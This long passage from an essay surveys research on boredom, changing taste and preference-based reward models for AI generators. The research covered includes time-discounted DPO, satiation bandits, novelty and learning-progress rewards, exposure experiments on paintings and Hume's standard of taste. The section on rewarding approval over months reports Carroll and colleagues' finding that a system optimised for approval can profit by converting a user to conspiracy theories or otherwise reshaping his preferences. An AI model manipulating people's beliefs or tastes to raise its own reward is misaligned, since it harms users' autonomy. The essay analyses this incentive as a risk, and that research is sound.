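Single words should be easier to track over time than a whole style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compares about 20,000 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. Plain words such as "use", "good" and "then" became less common after ChatGPT's release, while "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common. Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 passages from the earlier papers, and the wording changed in similar ways. Other researchers have found that language models overuse "delve", "crucial" and "intricate".

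These counts show the words spreading, but not whether readers tired of "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI, because Miletić and Falk treat the whole later period as one block. Even a sharp fall in its use would be hard to interpret, since writers might avoid the word so that nobody suspects them of using AI, or a company might train its next model to use it less. Either could happen without changing how most readers feel about the word. Researchers would need to ask readers directly, by showing them the same sentence with and without "delve" every few months.

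Miletić and Falk asked 20 experts in the field to compare original passages with versions polished by a language model. On the whole, the experts found the polished versions clearer and more exciting, but they also expressed negative attitudes towards language models.

Learning where a text came from can change a reader's reaction within seconds. Brennan (2026), in *A Silver Lining of Slop*, describes reading something online, noticing a dash or a typical phrase, and realising "in horror" that no human wrote it. Brennan feels frustrated at the wasted time and angry with the person who posted it only after this realisation. Unlike boredom, which builds up over many texts, this annoyance begins with a discovery about a single text.

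In the study of 303 people, Smith found that participants tended to give higher liking ratings to landscapes they thought were human work (a correlation of 0.38). All the landscapes came from DALL·E 2, but participants had been told that digital artists made some of them. They may have liked those pictures because they thought an artist had made them, or assumed that an artist had made the ones they liked. The second explanation seems to fit a poetry experiment that Klinge and colleagues describe. Readers liked ChatGPT's poems more than real poets' work, and were also more likely to think that a human had written them.

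A reader who identifies AI prose by its mannerisms will misjudge the origin of AI text that lacks them and human text that has them. Such mistakes make it hard to learn from experience how good AI prose is. The reader could go on believing that all AI prose is bad even if much of it had improved.

To separate boredom from the effect of the AI label, researchers would have to vary both readers' exposure to AI text and the label. They could show the same passages to newcomers and heavy readers of AI text, telling some people in each group that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. If heavy readers disliked the passages whatever the label, the cause would be exposure or poor quality. If both groups disliked them only under the AI label, changing the style would help little.

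Ordinary preference data would not reveal a general dislike of AI authorship. Labellers usually compare two AI outputs and know that a model wrote both. If that knowledge lowers each output's appeal by the same amount, the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores stays the same. The dislike affects the scores only when one output sounds more like AI than the other. What sounds like AI changes as people learn new signs of it, such as the word "delve", which labellers in 2022 had no reason to mark down.

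## Reward functions that allow for boredom and changing taste

Developers could keep their scores up to date with taste by collecting new labels and giving them more weight than old ones. More ambitious designs keep a record of what each person has seen, simulate an observer who gets used to things, or reward a system for how much people approve of its work over months. Most tests so far have used either simulated people or no people.

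### Giving old labels less weight

Standard training counts a label from three years ago as much as one from last week. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) changes this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO gives an output a high score if training has made it much more probable. Those scores still come from past comparisons, so they can go out of date too.

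In Son and colleagues' version, a comparison made at time t adds this much to the loss at the present time T:

γ^(T−1−t) · [−log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected))]

The part in brackets is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The weight in front of it shrinks as a label ages, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast. If γ is 0.95 and each step is a month, the newest labels have a weight of 1 and labels two years older have a weight of 0.29.

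Suppose a company has gathered poster comparisons at a steady rate for three years. People chose style a 76% of the time in the first two years, but only 48% of the time in the last. If all comparisons have equal weight, style a wins 67% of them. If each comparison's weight is multiplied by γ = 0.95 for every month of age, style a still wins 61%, so the generator would go on favouring a style that most people no longer prefer. With γ = 0.8, it wins 50%, which is close to the current 48%. But the weights then add up to only five months' worth of comparisons, so random errors matter more.

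Son and colleagues proved a limit on how far a simplified generator can fall short of the best one for present preferences. The shortfall is at most roughly proportional to

√B / n^(1/4)

where B is the total distance that preferences have moved and n is the number of labels. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times under standard results for fixed preferences. The best γ also depends on B, which developers would have to know in advance. If labels arrive at a steady rate and taste also moves at a steady rate, B grows as fast as n and the limit rises over time. The theorem therefore promises improvement only if taste settles down as the labels accumulate.

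The experiments tested the language model Llama-2-7B on artificial drift in preferences. In one experiment, opinions on global issues changed gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The new method predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In another, the labels came from one existing reward model until a certain date and from a second one after it. The new method's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and reversed most of the labels. When preferences didn't change, the new method did as well as ordinary DPO.

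Son and colleagues also added the date to each prompt, but this made little difference. A generator given the date doesn't necessarily learn to use it.

In all these tests, preferences changed once and never went back. If hemlines return every 20 years, labels from the previous cycle could help predict the next one. But with γ = 0.95 per month, a 20-year-old label has less than 1/200,000 of a new label's weight.

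In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) give an AI assistant a written memory of a user's preferences, which it revises when the user corrects it. In their example, the assistant brings Kate a Coke, learns that she prefers tea when sleepy, and later learns that she has switched to coffee. They proved that an assistant that never uses such corrections keeps making mistakes in proportion to the time it runs, while one that updates after its first error makes about one mistake per change of preference. That guarantee is good for preferences that rarely change, but much weaker for boredom, which could change what someone wants after every few songs.

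*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies how to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, without retraining. They proved that a simplified version of the network behind most language models can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Also giving the network the time each choice took solves the problem, because a quick answer suggests a strong preference. With art, a slow answer could also mean that the work takes time to understand.

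### Drift or inconsistent answers

Recent labels deserve extra weight only if people's preferences have really changed. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues offers a way to check. Participants saw each repeated pair twice within a session and again in later sessions. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. The models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Steady random error would reduce agreement by about the same amount whatever the gap, so some of the changes probably lasted.

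A developer could do the same with pictures, repeating some pairs within an hour and again a year later. If people are equally inconsistent on both occasions, the share whose preference really changed is

(disagreement after a year − disagreement within an hour) / (1 − 2 × disagreement within an hour)

If 12% of answers differ within an hour and 30% differ after a year, about 24% of preferences have changed. The estimate will be too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency. To make remembering harder, Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients' features and varied which patient appeared on the left.

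Even real changes in taste may not affect a pooled reward model. If as many people move towards a style as away from it, its average score stays the same. A lasting change in how people answer also isn't always a change in taste. Labellers may simplify how they decide, as some people in the kidney study seemed to. If they do so because they are tired, their answers get worse over time, and giving recent labels more weight would favour the worst data.

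### When retraining makes things worse

Fresh labels can also make a generator alternate between styles. In the earlier two-style example, A has a first-sight appeal of 1.0 and B has 0.9, and each loses 0.5 times its share of a reader's recent reading. Suppose "recent" means the past month, the generator supplies everything the reader reads, and it makes only the higher-scoring style. This time the labels come from regular readers, since newcomers would always prefer A.

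After a month of A, these readers rate A at 0.5 and B at 0.9, so the retrained generator switches to B. Over the next month they read B, and its appeal falls from 0.9 to 0.4, averaging 0.65. Meanwhile A recovers to 1.0, so readers rate it higher in the next round of labels and the generator switches back. A's appeal then falls from 1.0 to 0.5 over the month, averaging 0.75. With monthly retraining, the generator alternates between the styles and appeal averages 0.70, almost as good as the best fixed mix.

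If the developers retrain less often, readers spend longer with a style they have tired of. With k months between retrainings, average appeal is 0.45 + 0.25/k.

| Retraining | Average appeal |
|---|---|
| Every month | 0.70 |
| Every 2 months | 0.58 |
| Every 5 months | 0.50 |
| Every 12 months | 0.47 |
| Never | 0.50 |

Retraining once a year is worse than never retraining, because readers then spend half their time with B, whose appeal falls to 0.4, while A's appeal never falls below 0.5. If the developers retrained almost continuously, A would stay at about 60% of recent reading, and average appeal would again be 0.70.

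Keeping all the old labels at full weight would stop the switching, but the generator would go back to making only A. Labels from the end of an A period favour B by 60 to 40, and labels from the end of a B period favour A by 65 to 35. If the developers pool them equally, A wins 52% of the comparisons, about the same as with newcomers.

The trouble is that no weighting of past labels can show how much A a reader has just read.

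### Keeping track of what people have seen

Recommendation researchers have studied this problem with "bandits", programs that repeatedly choose one option and observe only the reward from that choice. Many are designed to earn nearly as much as they would by always choosing the single best option. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) notes that this is a poor target when an option's reward recovers after a break from it. For a music service, the target would be the results of playing one song forever.

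In 2018, Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica introduced "recharging bandits", in which an option's reward rises with the time since its last use, but more and more slowly. According to *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021), always choosing the option with the highest immediate reward earns at least half the greatest possible total in their model. *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) says that Kleinberg and Immorlica also found a planning method that can get as close to the greatest total as the user wants, though getting closer takes more computing.

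Fashions may not recover this way. A style might look embarrassing for 15 years and then suddenly regain its charm, so most of the recovery comes late. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) allows for this because it requires only that rewards never fall as the rest period gets longer.

Without steady recovery, always choosing the option with the highest immediate reward can lead to a much lower total reward than taking breaks. The 2021 analysis of satiation gives an example in which one option gives a reward of 1 after a break but almost nothing if repeated, and the other always gives 0. If "almost nothing" is 0.01, someone who always picks the better option never takes a break and gets a total of 1.99 over 100 rounds, while someone who alternates gets 50. Das Sarma and colleagues' soda drinker gained from breaks for the same reason.

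Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, track boredom as a running total:

boredom now = q · (previous boredom + 1 if the item was just used)

reward = fresh appeal − sensitivity · boredom

Here q, between 0 and 1, is the share of boredom that carries over from one turn to the next. Suppose a song has a fresh appeal of 5, a sensitivity of 2 and q = 0.5. If someone plays it every turn, their enjoyment starts at 5, falls to 4, 3.5 and 3.25, and eventually settles at about 3. Skipping one turn then brings their enjoyment back to 4, and skipping two brings it back to 4.5.

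If all the songs have the same values, the best plan is to play them in rotation. A program that always picks whichever song is best at the moment will do this without knowing the values. If the songs differ, it has to plan ahead. Leqi and colleagues simulated 30 turns with five options. Finding the best plan for all 30 turns took about 27 minutes, but planning up to 15 turns at a time took less than two seconds and got nearly as much reward.

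To learn the values for a new user, the program plays each option many times in a row, measures how fast the reward falls, and then plans what to play. The average loss per turn shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of turns. But with five songs and 1,000 turns, the learning stage would play each song about 20 times in a row, and a real listener, unlike a simulated one, would probably leave.

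The method also assumes that repetition never increases liking. If a listener grew to like a difficult piece, the estimated sensitivity should be negative, but the program takes its absolute value. It would record the growing enjoyment as growing boredom and stop playing the piece as the listener began to like it. Leqi and colleagues suggest modelling increases in liking, such as brand loyalty, in future work.

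Leqi and colleagues also treat each option separately, but they point out that someone sick of one restaurant's pizza will probably avoid another's too. To apply the idea to styles, a developer could combine their rule with the earlier one, in which boredom spreads to similar works:

score = R(x) − b · Σ q^age · e^(−distance)

The sum covers every work the person has seen, taking into account its age and its distance from the new work x, and b is the person's sensitivity. A recent, similar work lowers the score a lot, while an old or different one hardly affects it. In the two-style example, always choosing the style with the higher appeal for regular readers would keep A at about 60% of their reading, which gives an appeal of 0.70. The best fixed mix gives 0.7025, so planning further ahead would gain very little.

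Such a score needs a measure of distance that matches what people find similar, and a record of what each person has already seen. A company knows what its own system has shown someone, but not what they have seen elsewhere. If someone reads chatbot prose all day at work, a different company's writing tool would still treat that style as new to them.

### Rewarding what is unusual

Developers could have a program stand in for an audience that has seen a lot, instead of recording each person's history. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) did this in *CAN* with "creative adversarial networks", which they based directly on Berlyne's and Martindale's theories. They began with a generative adversarial network, which trains two programs against each other. One, the generator, makes images, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real paintings. The generator therefore learns to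 imitate existing art.

Elgammal and colleagues also taught the discriminator to recognise styles such as Baroque and Impressionism. Their generator did best when the discriminator accepted an image as art but couldn't say which style it belonged to. With K styles, and p₁ to p_K as the discriminator's probabilities for them, the penalty for a recognisable style is

−Σ [(1/K) · log p_k + (1 − 1/K) · log(1 − p_k)]

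The penalty is smallest when the discriminator assigns every style the same probability. With two styles, the penalty is 1.39 if each gets 50% and 4.62 if one gets 99%. The images must also pass as art, which limits how strange they can get, much as Martindale thought audiences limit artists.

In Elgammal and colleagues' experiments, people could not distinguish the generated images from contemporary artists' work shown at top art fairs. This doesn't show that people would keep liking the images. An image can also score well by evenly blending known styles, and thousands of such blends could become a familiar style themselves. The researchers' general model of an artist has a memory that keeps taking in new art. Without such updates, the discriminator's list of styles would go out of date, just as preference labels do.

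A more direct approach is to reward improbability. Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, first generate 5,000 numerical descriptions of images for a prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle", to find out what typical results look like. They then push the generator towards images that are improbable compared with these, using Berlyne's term for the quantity they increase:

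arousal potential = −log P(x)

This reward uses a bell-shaped distribution to represent typical results, so it keeps growing as an image moves away from the centre. Unlike Berlyne's curve, it never peaks and turns down. Song and Elgammal let the process run freely on pictures of aliens while people rated the images' creativity from 0 to 5. Ratings climbed to about 4, then fell to 0 as the images became too strange.

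Their full method therefore adds two limits. One keeps the image close to the meaning of the prompt. The other uses a second model to check every 25 steps whether the image still shows, for example, a vehicle, and stops training if it doesn't. These limits can prevent nonsense, but an improbable, recognisable image can still be dull. Song and Elgammal also include a way to steer away from groups of images that look unappealing, but somebody has to pick out those groups.

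### Rewarding what an observer can learn

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed learning progress as a measure that can distinguish an interesting surprise from a meaningless one. In his theory, a work is interesting if it improves an observer's ability to predict. An observer learns nothing from a blank page, which is predictable from the start, or from random noise, which never becomes more predictable.

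Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, turns this into a training signal. A "Creator" makes an image, and an "Appraiser" tries to reproduce it from a compressed description. The Appraiser's first error is L₀. It then takes a few learning steps on that one image, which reduce its error to L_T. The basic reward is

R = L₀ − L_T

The Creator can calculate how each change to the image would affect the Appraiser's learning and use this to make the image more learnable.

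In practice, this difference gives too much credit to noise. A very large first error leaves plenty of room for improvement, even if the Appraiser never comes close to reproducing the image. Ren therefore multiplies the difference by two factors:

R = (L₀ − L_T) · exp(−(L₀ − μ)² / 2σ²) · exp(−L_T / τ)

The first factor is largest when the initial error is near a chosen level μ, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks on either side. The second is small if the image is still hard to reproduce after learning, and τ sets how strict this factor is. The table applies the formula to invented errors, with μ = 0.1 and σ = τ = 0.05.

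| Image | L₀ | L_T | Difference | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digit | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Unfamiliar letter | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.027 |
| Digit mixed with noise | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Pure noise | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | almost 0 |

Ren found the same order in tests with an Appraiser trained on handwritten digits. It gave Korean and Greek characters higher rewards than noisy digits that were equally unfamiliar at first, and gave pure noise almost nothing. The comparison with noisy digits is the better evidence for learning progress, because initial unfamiliarity can't explain the difference in reward. Pure noise earns little mainly because of the extra factors, the first of which is highest at a middle level of unfamiliarity. Ren has built in something like Berlyne's inverted-U by hand, so the method can't be evidence that such a curve arises from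 learning.

A rival method that only pushed images away from familiar ones made the digits stranger without making them learnable. The advantage of Ren's method is harder to see with photographs. Ren used the image generator Stable Diffusion and an Appraiser that learned to match each image to its prompt. The prompt "A photo of a lion" could produce a lion made of autumn leaves. Another model checked whether each image still fit its prompt, and Ren measured how far the images that passed were from ordinary results.

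| Method | Images that still fit the prompt | Typical distance from ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion | 96% | 0.11 |
| Learning progress, smallest Appraiser update | 62% | 0.41 |
| Learning progress, next size up | 27% | 0.53 |
| Pushing away from reference images, moderate | 73% | 0.38 |
| Pushing away from reference images, strong | 28% | 0.58 |
| Following the prompt less closely | 64% | 0.47 |

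Just changing an ordinary setting so that the images follow the prompt less closely did slightly better on both measures than the gentlest learning-progress method. Ren says the pictures made with that setting looked washed out and blurry, which neither measure detects. Nobody asked people which images they liked or found creative.

The main limitation for studying boredom is that Ren resets the Appraiser before each image, so the thousandth lion made of leaves would earn as much reward as the first. Ren suggests giving the Appraiser a memory, which would make a repeated style less surprising and so less rewarding. This fits Szpunar and colleagues' suggestion that listeners get bored when they have nothing left to learn from a piece.

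But an Appraiser with a perfect memory would never recover from boredom, whereas listeners can after a rest. Madison and Schiölde's participants also came to like simple music more and more over 28 hearings, long after they could have learned much from it. Learning progress may therefore be a better measure of interest than of liking.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes a related quantity that leaves some pleasure in familiar things. It concerns how people and machines choose goals, but we can apply it to a song. If V is the value of an experience and V̂ is the value the person expects, then

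appeal = V − (1 − α) · V̂

where α is between 0 and 1. With V = 1 and α = 0.3, a song that someone expects nothing from has an appeal of 1. Once they know exactly how good it is, its appeal is 0.3. Gershman connects this to hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to get used to good things, and cites a gambling experiment in which momentary happiness depended on whether recent results had been better than expected. The formula still has no recovery after rest, unless people's expectations fade.

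People can also act as the observer with a memory. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 30,076 AI agents that post on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Each agent's posts became less varied over the weeks. The researchers interviewed 11 people who run agents and surveyed 53. People whose agents had the most varied posts placed more value on novelty and supplied new material when the posts became repetitive. Others noticed the repetition too, but cared less about it. The study can't show that these habits caused the variety, and posts can be varied without anyone enjoying them.

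### Rewarding approval over months

A more direct way to avoid the faults of first-sight ratings is to reward a system for what people think of it over a long period. Kirk and colleagues' participants found warm chatbots much less engaging, compared with cold ones, after a month than on the first day. Training a system on the whole month's ratings would account for this change. The system could also learn to stop using a favourite style for a while, or to offer a difficult piece that people come to like later.

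Carroll and colleagues explain that a system rewarded for whatever approval people give at each moment can earn more by changing what they approve of. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first, so the system loses 100 points. But it turns him into a believer, and each later conspiracy theory earns 100 points. Over three or more steps, the system scores higher by converting Bob than by leaving him alone.

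Taste can change in the same way, though with less at stake. Suppose a reader's enjoyment of each demanding story is 0.6. Their enjoyment of each formulaic story would be only 0.4 for the first 50, then rise to 0.7.

| Number of stories | Total from demanding stories | Total from formulaic stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 150 | 90 | 90 |
| 500 | 300 | 335 |

A system trained on totals over 50 stories would serve the reader's existing taste, while one trained on totals over 500 would change it. This requires no plan to manipulate the reader, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high totals. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If people's average approval is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that optimizes over a long enough period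 will do best by causing the change.

If we swapped "demanding" and "formulaic" in this example, the same numbers would describe a good literature course. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with identical numbers could make the influence in their own examples seem welcome too. A developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether a system has educated someone's taste or lowered it.

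Rewarding only short-term approval would rule out slow changes like this one, but it could encourage clickbait, which gets a good response at once and later makes people trust the service less. A system has to look further ahead to detect that loss of trust, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

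### Whose taste, and when

A developer therefore has to decide which of a person's tastes should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, restated here in terms of taste.

| Taste that counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's taste at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Their taste at the end, looking back | Any influence is acceptable if they approve afterwards |
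| Their taste at the start | The system may hold them to tastes they would have outgrown |
| The taste they would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping them develop further |
| Their taste at each moment, if the system leaves its natural course unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their taste now, ignoring the future | The system may choose clickbait |
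| One taste chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every taste they might come to have, all of which must prefer the result to having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Using the starting taste as the reward doesn't even protect that taste. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would be miserable as one. A system that served his ambition would push him into a life he disliked and keep pushing after he changed his mind. Similarly, a listener might ask a music service to turn them into an opera lover and then spend years hearing opera they don't enjoy.

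Several designs already contain one of these answers, whether or not their developers intended it. A fixed reward model uses people's taste at the start. Son and colleagues say their method treats present preferences as the right ones, but that future users will still be using a generator fitted to earlier preferences. Ordinary preference training comes close to using people's taste at the end, because labellers judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them.

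New labels don't solve this problem either. Once a system has changed what people like, they will sincerely report their new preferences, and a reward model retrained on those reports will give the system a high score. Carroll and colleagues warn that even regular retraining may not undo a taste the system has locked in.

Developers could at least measure the system's influence on taste. They could give a randomly chosen group of users much less of its output for a year, then ask both that group and the other users to judge the same works, including many that the system didn't make. The difference between the groups' judgments would show how far the system had changed people's taste. The comparison would underestimate the change if the group with less exposure saw the same style elsewhere. It also couldn't show whether the change was for the better, and the two groups might disagree about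 that.

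## Can a model trained on past taste recognise work ahead of it?

When the painter Gustave Caillebotte died in 1894, he left his collection of Impressionist art to the French state. The salon painter Jean-Léon Gérôme reportedly said that accepting "such filth" would be "a blot on morality" (Cutting, 2003). After years of haggling, partly over where to hang so many pictures, the state took 38 works and rejected the rest. Some of those 38 are now among the best-known paintings in Paris.

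A reward model trained on the opinions of Gérôme's circle would have given these paintings low scores, and more labels from the same people would not have raised them. Whether a model could have done better depends on what "ahead of its time" means, and on whether the paintings' later fame shows that Gérôme was wrong.

### Three meanings of "ahead"

A work can be ahead because taste is already moving towards it, as when a designer shortens skirts a year before everyone else. A model could recognise such work if its labels had dates and covered enough years to show the trend or a cycle regular enough to forecast.

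A work can also be ahead of taste because people have to learn how to read, look at or listen to it, even if general taste isn't moving towards it. A difficult piece of music, for example, may please a listener only on the fifth hearing. To recognise such a work, a model would need ratings from people who had spent time with difficult works, including some they never came to enjoy.

A work may be good by a standard that doesn't depend on whether people ever like it. Someone who believes in such standards can say that a novel was great even if every copy burned before anyone read it. No record of preferences, however long, could show that a model had recognised this kind of quality. Its developers would need other evidence, such as reasons that skilled critics can give and defend.

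Picking out unusual work isn't enough in any of these cases. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) calls a paper prescient if it combines keywords or sources in a way that was unexpected when it appeared but became routine within two years. Chinese researchers wrote more than their share of both prescient papers and papers in areas that then declined, and the two groups can be told apart only in hindsight.

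### Hume's test of time

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the philosopher David Hume tried to explain how taste could be a matter of feeling while some judgements were still better than others. He pointed out that some works please people in many countries over many centuries, as Homer had in Athens and Rome and still did in Paris and London two thousand years later. Hume thought authority or prejudice could make a bad poet popular for a while, but that this popularity would not survive among later readers and foreigners.

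Hume also described the critics whose verdict should count. These "true judges" have good sense, notice fine details, have practised judging the art in question, have compared many works and are free from prejudice. To illustrate noticing fine details, he retold a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

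Art critics seldom get the kind of proof that Hume's wine tasters got, when the barrel they said tasted of leather and iron turned out to contain a key on a leather strap. A common objection to Hume is that his account is circular, because good judges are the people who admire good works, and good works are the ones that good judges admire. The objection is only partly fair, since we can check whether a critic has practice, or can tell similar works apart, without first agreeing on which works are good. But Hume also accepted that good judges will differ with age and temperament, so a reader may prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50.

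If Hume is right, true judges can recognise a work's merit before the public does, and a reward model could learn from them. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers with and without creative-writing degrees disagreed about AI prose, so the model would probably learn something different from what it would learn from ordinary labellers. Lasting admiration for a work would confirm the judges' verdict, but only if people admire the work for its own qualities and not because they have seen it often or because it had a lucky start.

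### Paintings in library books

Cutting tested whether exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. The study began with 66 works, 64 from Caillebotte's collection and two that Caillebotte painted. Cutting paired each with another work by the same artist, similar in style, subject and date. To estimate how often people might have seen each picture, Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books.

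Shown each pair of pictures, 166 students preferred the one reproduced more often 59% of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, and recognition did not predict preference. A smaller group of academics and graduate students gave a similar result (57%), but children aged six to nine showed no preference (51%).

The simplest objection is that authors reproduce better paintings more often, and the students chose those paintings because they could see they were better. The children's choices don't rule this out, since Hume would expect children to lack practice. Cutting therefore ran another experiment, in which students saw about a dozen pictures for two seconds each at the start of each of 21 lectures. Over the course, the less often reproduced picture in each of 51 pairs appeared four times and the other appeared once. Afterwards, 116 students chose the more often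 reproduced picture only 48% of the time, while the earlier students had chosen it 57% of the time on the same pairs.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a few extra glimpses moved the gap in scores from 0.28 to −0.08. Quality can't explain the shift, because the paintings were the same, but it could still explain part of the original preference. Cutting also deliberately paired works that were as alike as possible, which gave exposure plenty of room to matter. The result therefore doesn't show that a few glimpses could make people prefer a clumsy painting to a fine one.

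In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a reply to the philosopher Bence Nanay, Cutting argues that exposure helps maintain a canon, the body of works that a culture esteems, but does not form it. Early collectors, museums and publicity matter more at the beginning. Cutting does not deny that quality matters, but set it aside for lack of a way to measure it. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, also argues that the exposure experiments, as people have usually used them, do not rule out facts about aesthetic value.

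Caillebotte's gift shows how hard it is to separate these causes. His pictures that went to the Musée d'Orsay appeared in the library books an average of 50 times each, and those that didn't appeared about 10 times. Students chose the Orsay pictures over their matches 53% of the time and the others 42% of the time. Once Cutting allowed for the number of reproductions, being in the Orsay made no further difference to the students' choices. The state may have picked the better pictures in the 1890s, or its choice may have led to a century of reproductions that made people like them more.

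### Eight histories of the same songs

Early luck can also affect which works succeed. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment in which 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

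In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who saw no download counts. Which songs succeeded also varied from world to world. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise almost any result was possible.

"Best" here means most popular among people who chose without seeing the counts. The experiment shows that luck can make a song more or less successful than present taste alone would. A song ahead of its time would have counted as one of the worst, and its failure in all eight worlds would have seemed to confirm that it was bad.

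*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. If so, many neglected songs failed because few people heard them. Sales and downloads depend partly on which works happen to get noticed, so a model trained on them would learn partly from luck. A reward model trained on paired comparisons would avoid that problem, because labellers have to look at both works.

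*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover from a bad start if enough people resist the majority and choose for themselves, since each of their choices gives others a reason to follow. Suppose four-fifths of each generation copy someone from the previous one, while the rest choose for themselves and pick the better of two songs 60% of the time. If bad luck leaves the better song with a 10% share at the start, it still takes the lead after eight generations. But if every generation shares a prejudice against the song, so that independent listeners pick it only 40% of the time, its share never rises above 40%.

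False information can also slow the recovery. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports that misleading people about the songs' popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and reduced total downloads.

### Seeing bad paintings often

A sceptic could conclude from Cutting's results that people come to like whatever they see most. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, using paintings they considered bad. They chose the American painter Thomas Kinkade, whose work many critics despise, and compared his paintings with little-known ones by the English artist John Everett Millais that had roughly similar subjects and colours.

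According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw paintings by Kinkade and Millais at different frequencies in class over seven weeks, then rated 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it. Ratings of the Millais paintings did not change significantly. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* quotes one of the researchers as saying that people liked the Millais paintings more after exposure, so the fall in Kinkade's ratings is the firmer result.

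Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of repeated exposure on how much people like a work depends on how good the work is. Meskin compares Thomas Kinkade's paintings to a badly made beer, which might seem fine at the first sip and undrinkable after a few more. If that is right, changes in a labeller's ratings could provide information about quality that the first rating doesn't, and developers could collect it by asking labellers to rate the same works again over several weeks.

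But Cutting objects that one artist can't represent all bad art. A proper test would need at least two bad painters and two good ones from the same period, and the results would have to be similar within each pair. The students may also have tired of something specific to Kinkade, such as the bright colours, without learning that the paintings were bad.

Meskin and colleagues write on Oxford University Press's blog that they had considered using a different painter, Eloyan, as their example of bad art, but dropped the idea after the paintings "grew on" them. They reasoned that if the paintings had been bad, they should have come to like them less. This raises another doubt, because using that rule to choose the paintings assumes part of what the experiment was supposed to test. Their experience with Eloyan also shows how people can come to like a work after learning how to look at it, even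 when they first chose it for being bad.

### A century of poetry reviews

None of these experiments tests whether a model trained on earlier judgements can predict later ones. Underwood and Sellers (2016), in *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, come much closer. They collected 360 volumes of English-language poetry that had been reviewed between 1820 and 1919 in at least one of 14 selective magazines, such as the *Atlantic* and the *Edinburgh Review*. They then took 360 volumes at random from a huge digital library, leaving out authors in the reviewed group. Most of the random volumes were by obscure poets.

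Their model used only the frequencies of 3,200 common words in each book. It gave every word a positive or negative weight and turned the weighted total into a probability that magazines had reviewed the book. For each prediction, the researchers trained the model without any other books by the same author, so that it couldn't rely on that author's habits.

| Who or what judged | Material | Accuracy |
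|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the whole century | All volumes | 77.5% |
| The same model, allowing for change over time | All volumes | 79.2% |
| Models trained on one quarter of the century | All volumes | 76.8% on average |
| Graduate students and professors | Single pages | 64% |

Models trained on 25 years of evidence did almost as well as one trained on the whole century, although Underwood and Sellers had expected standards to change so fast that they would need a new model every 20 years. The 76.8% accuracy of the 25-year models includes books from before and during each training period as well as after it, so it isn't purely a forecast. However, Underwood later found that such models lose little accuracy when they predict 25 or 50 years ahead.

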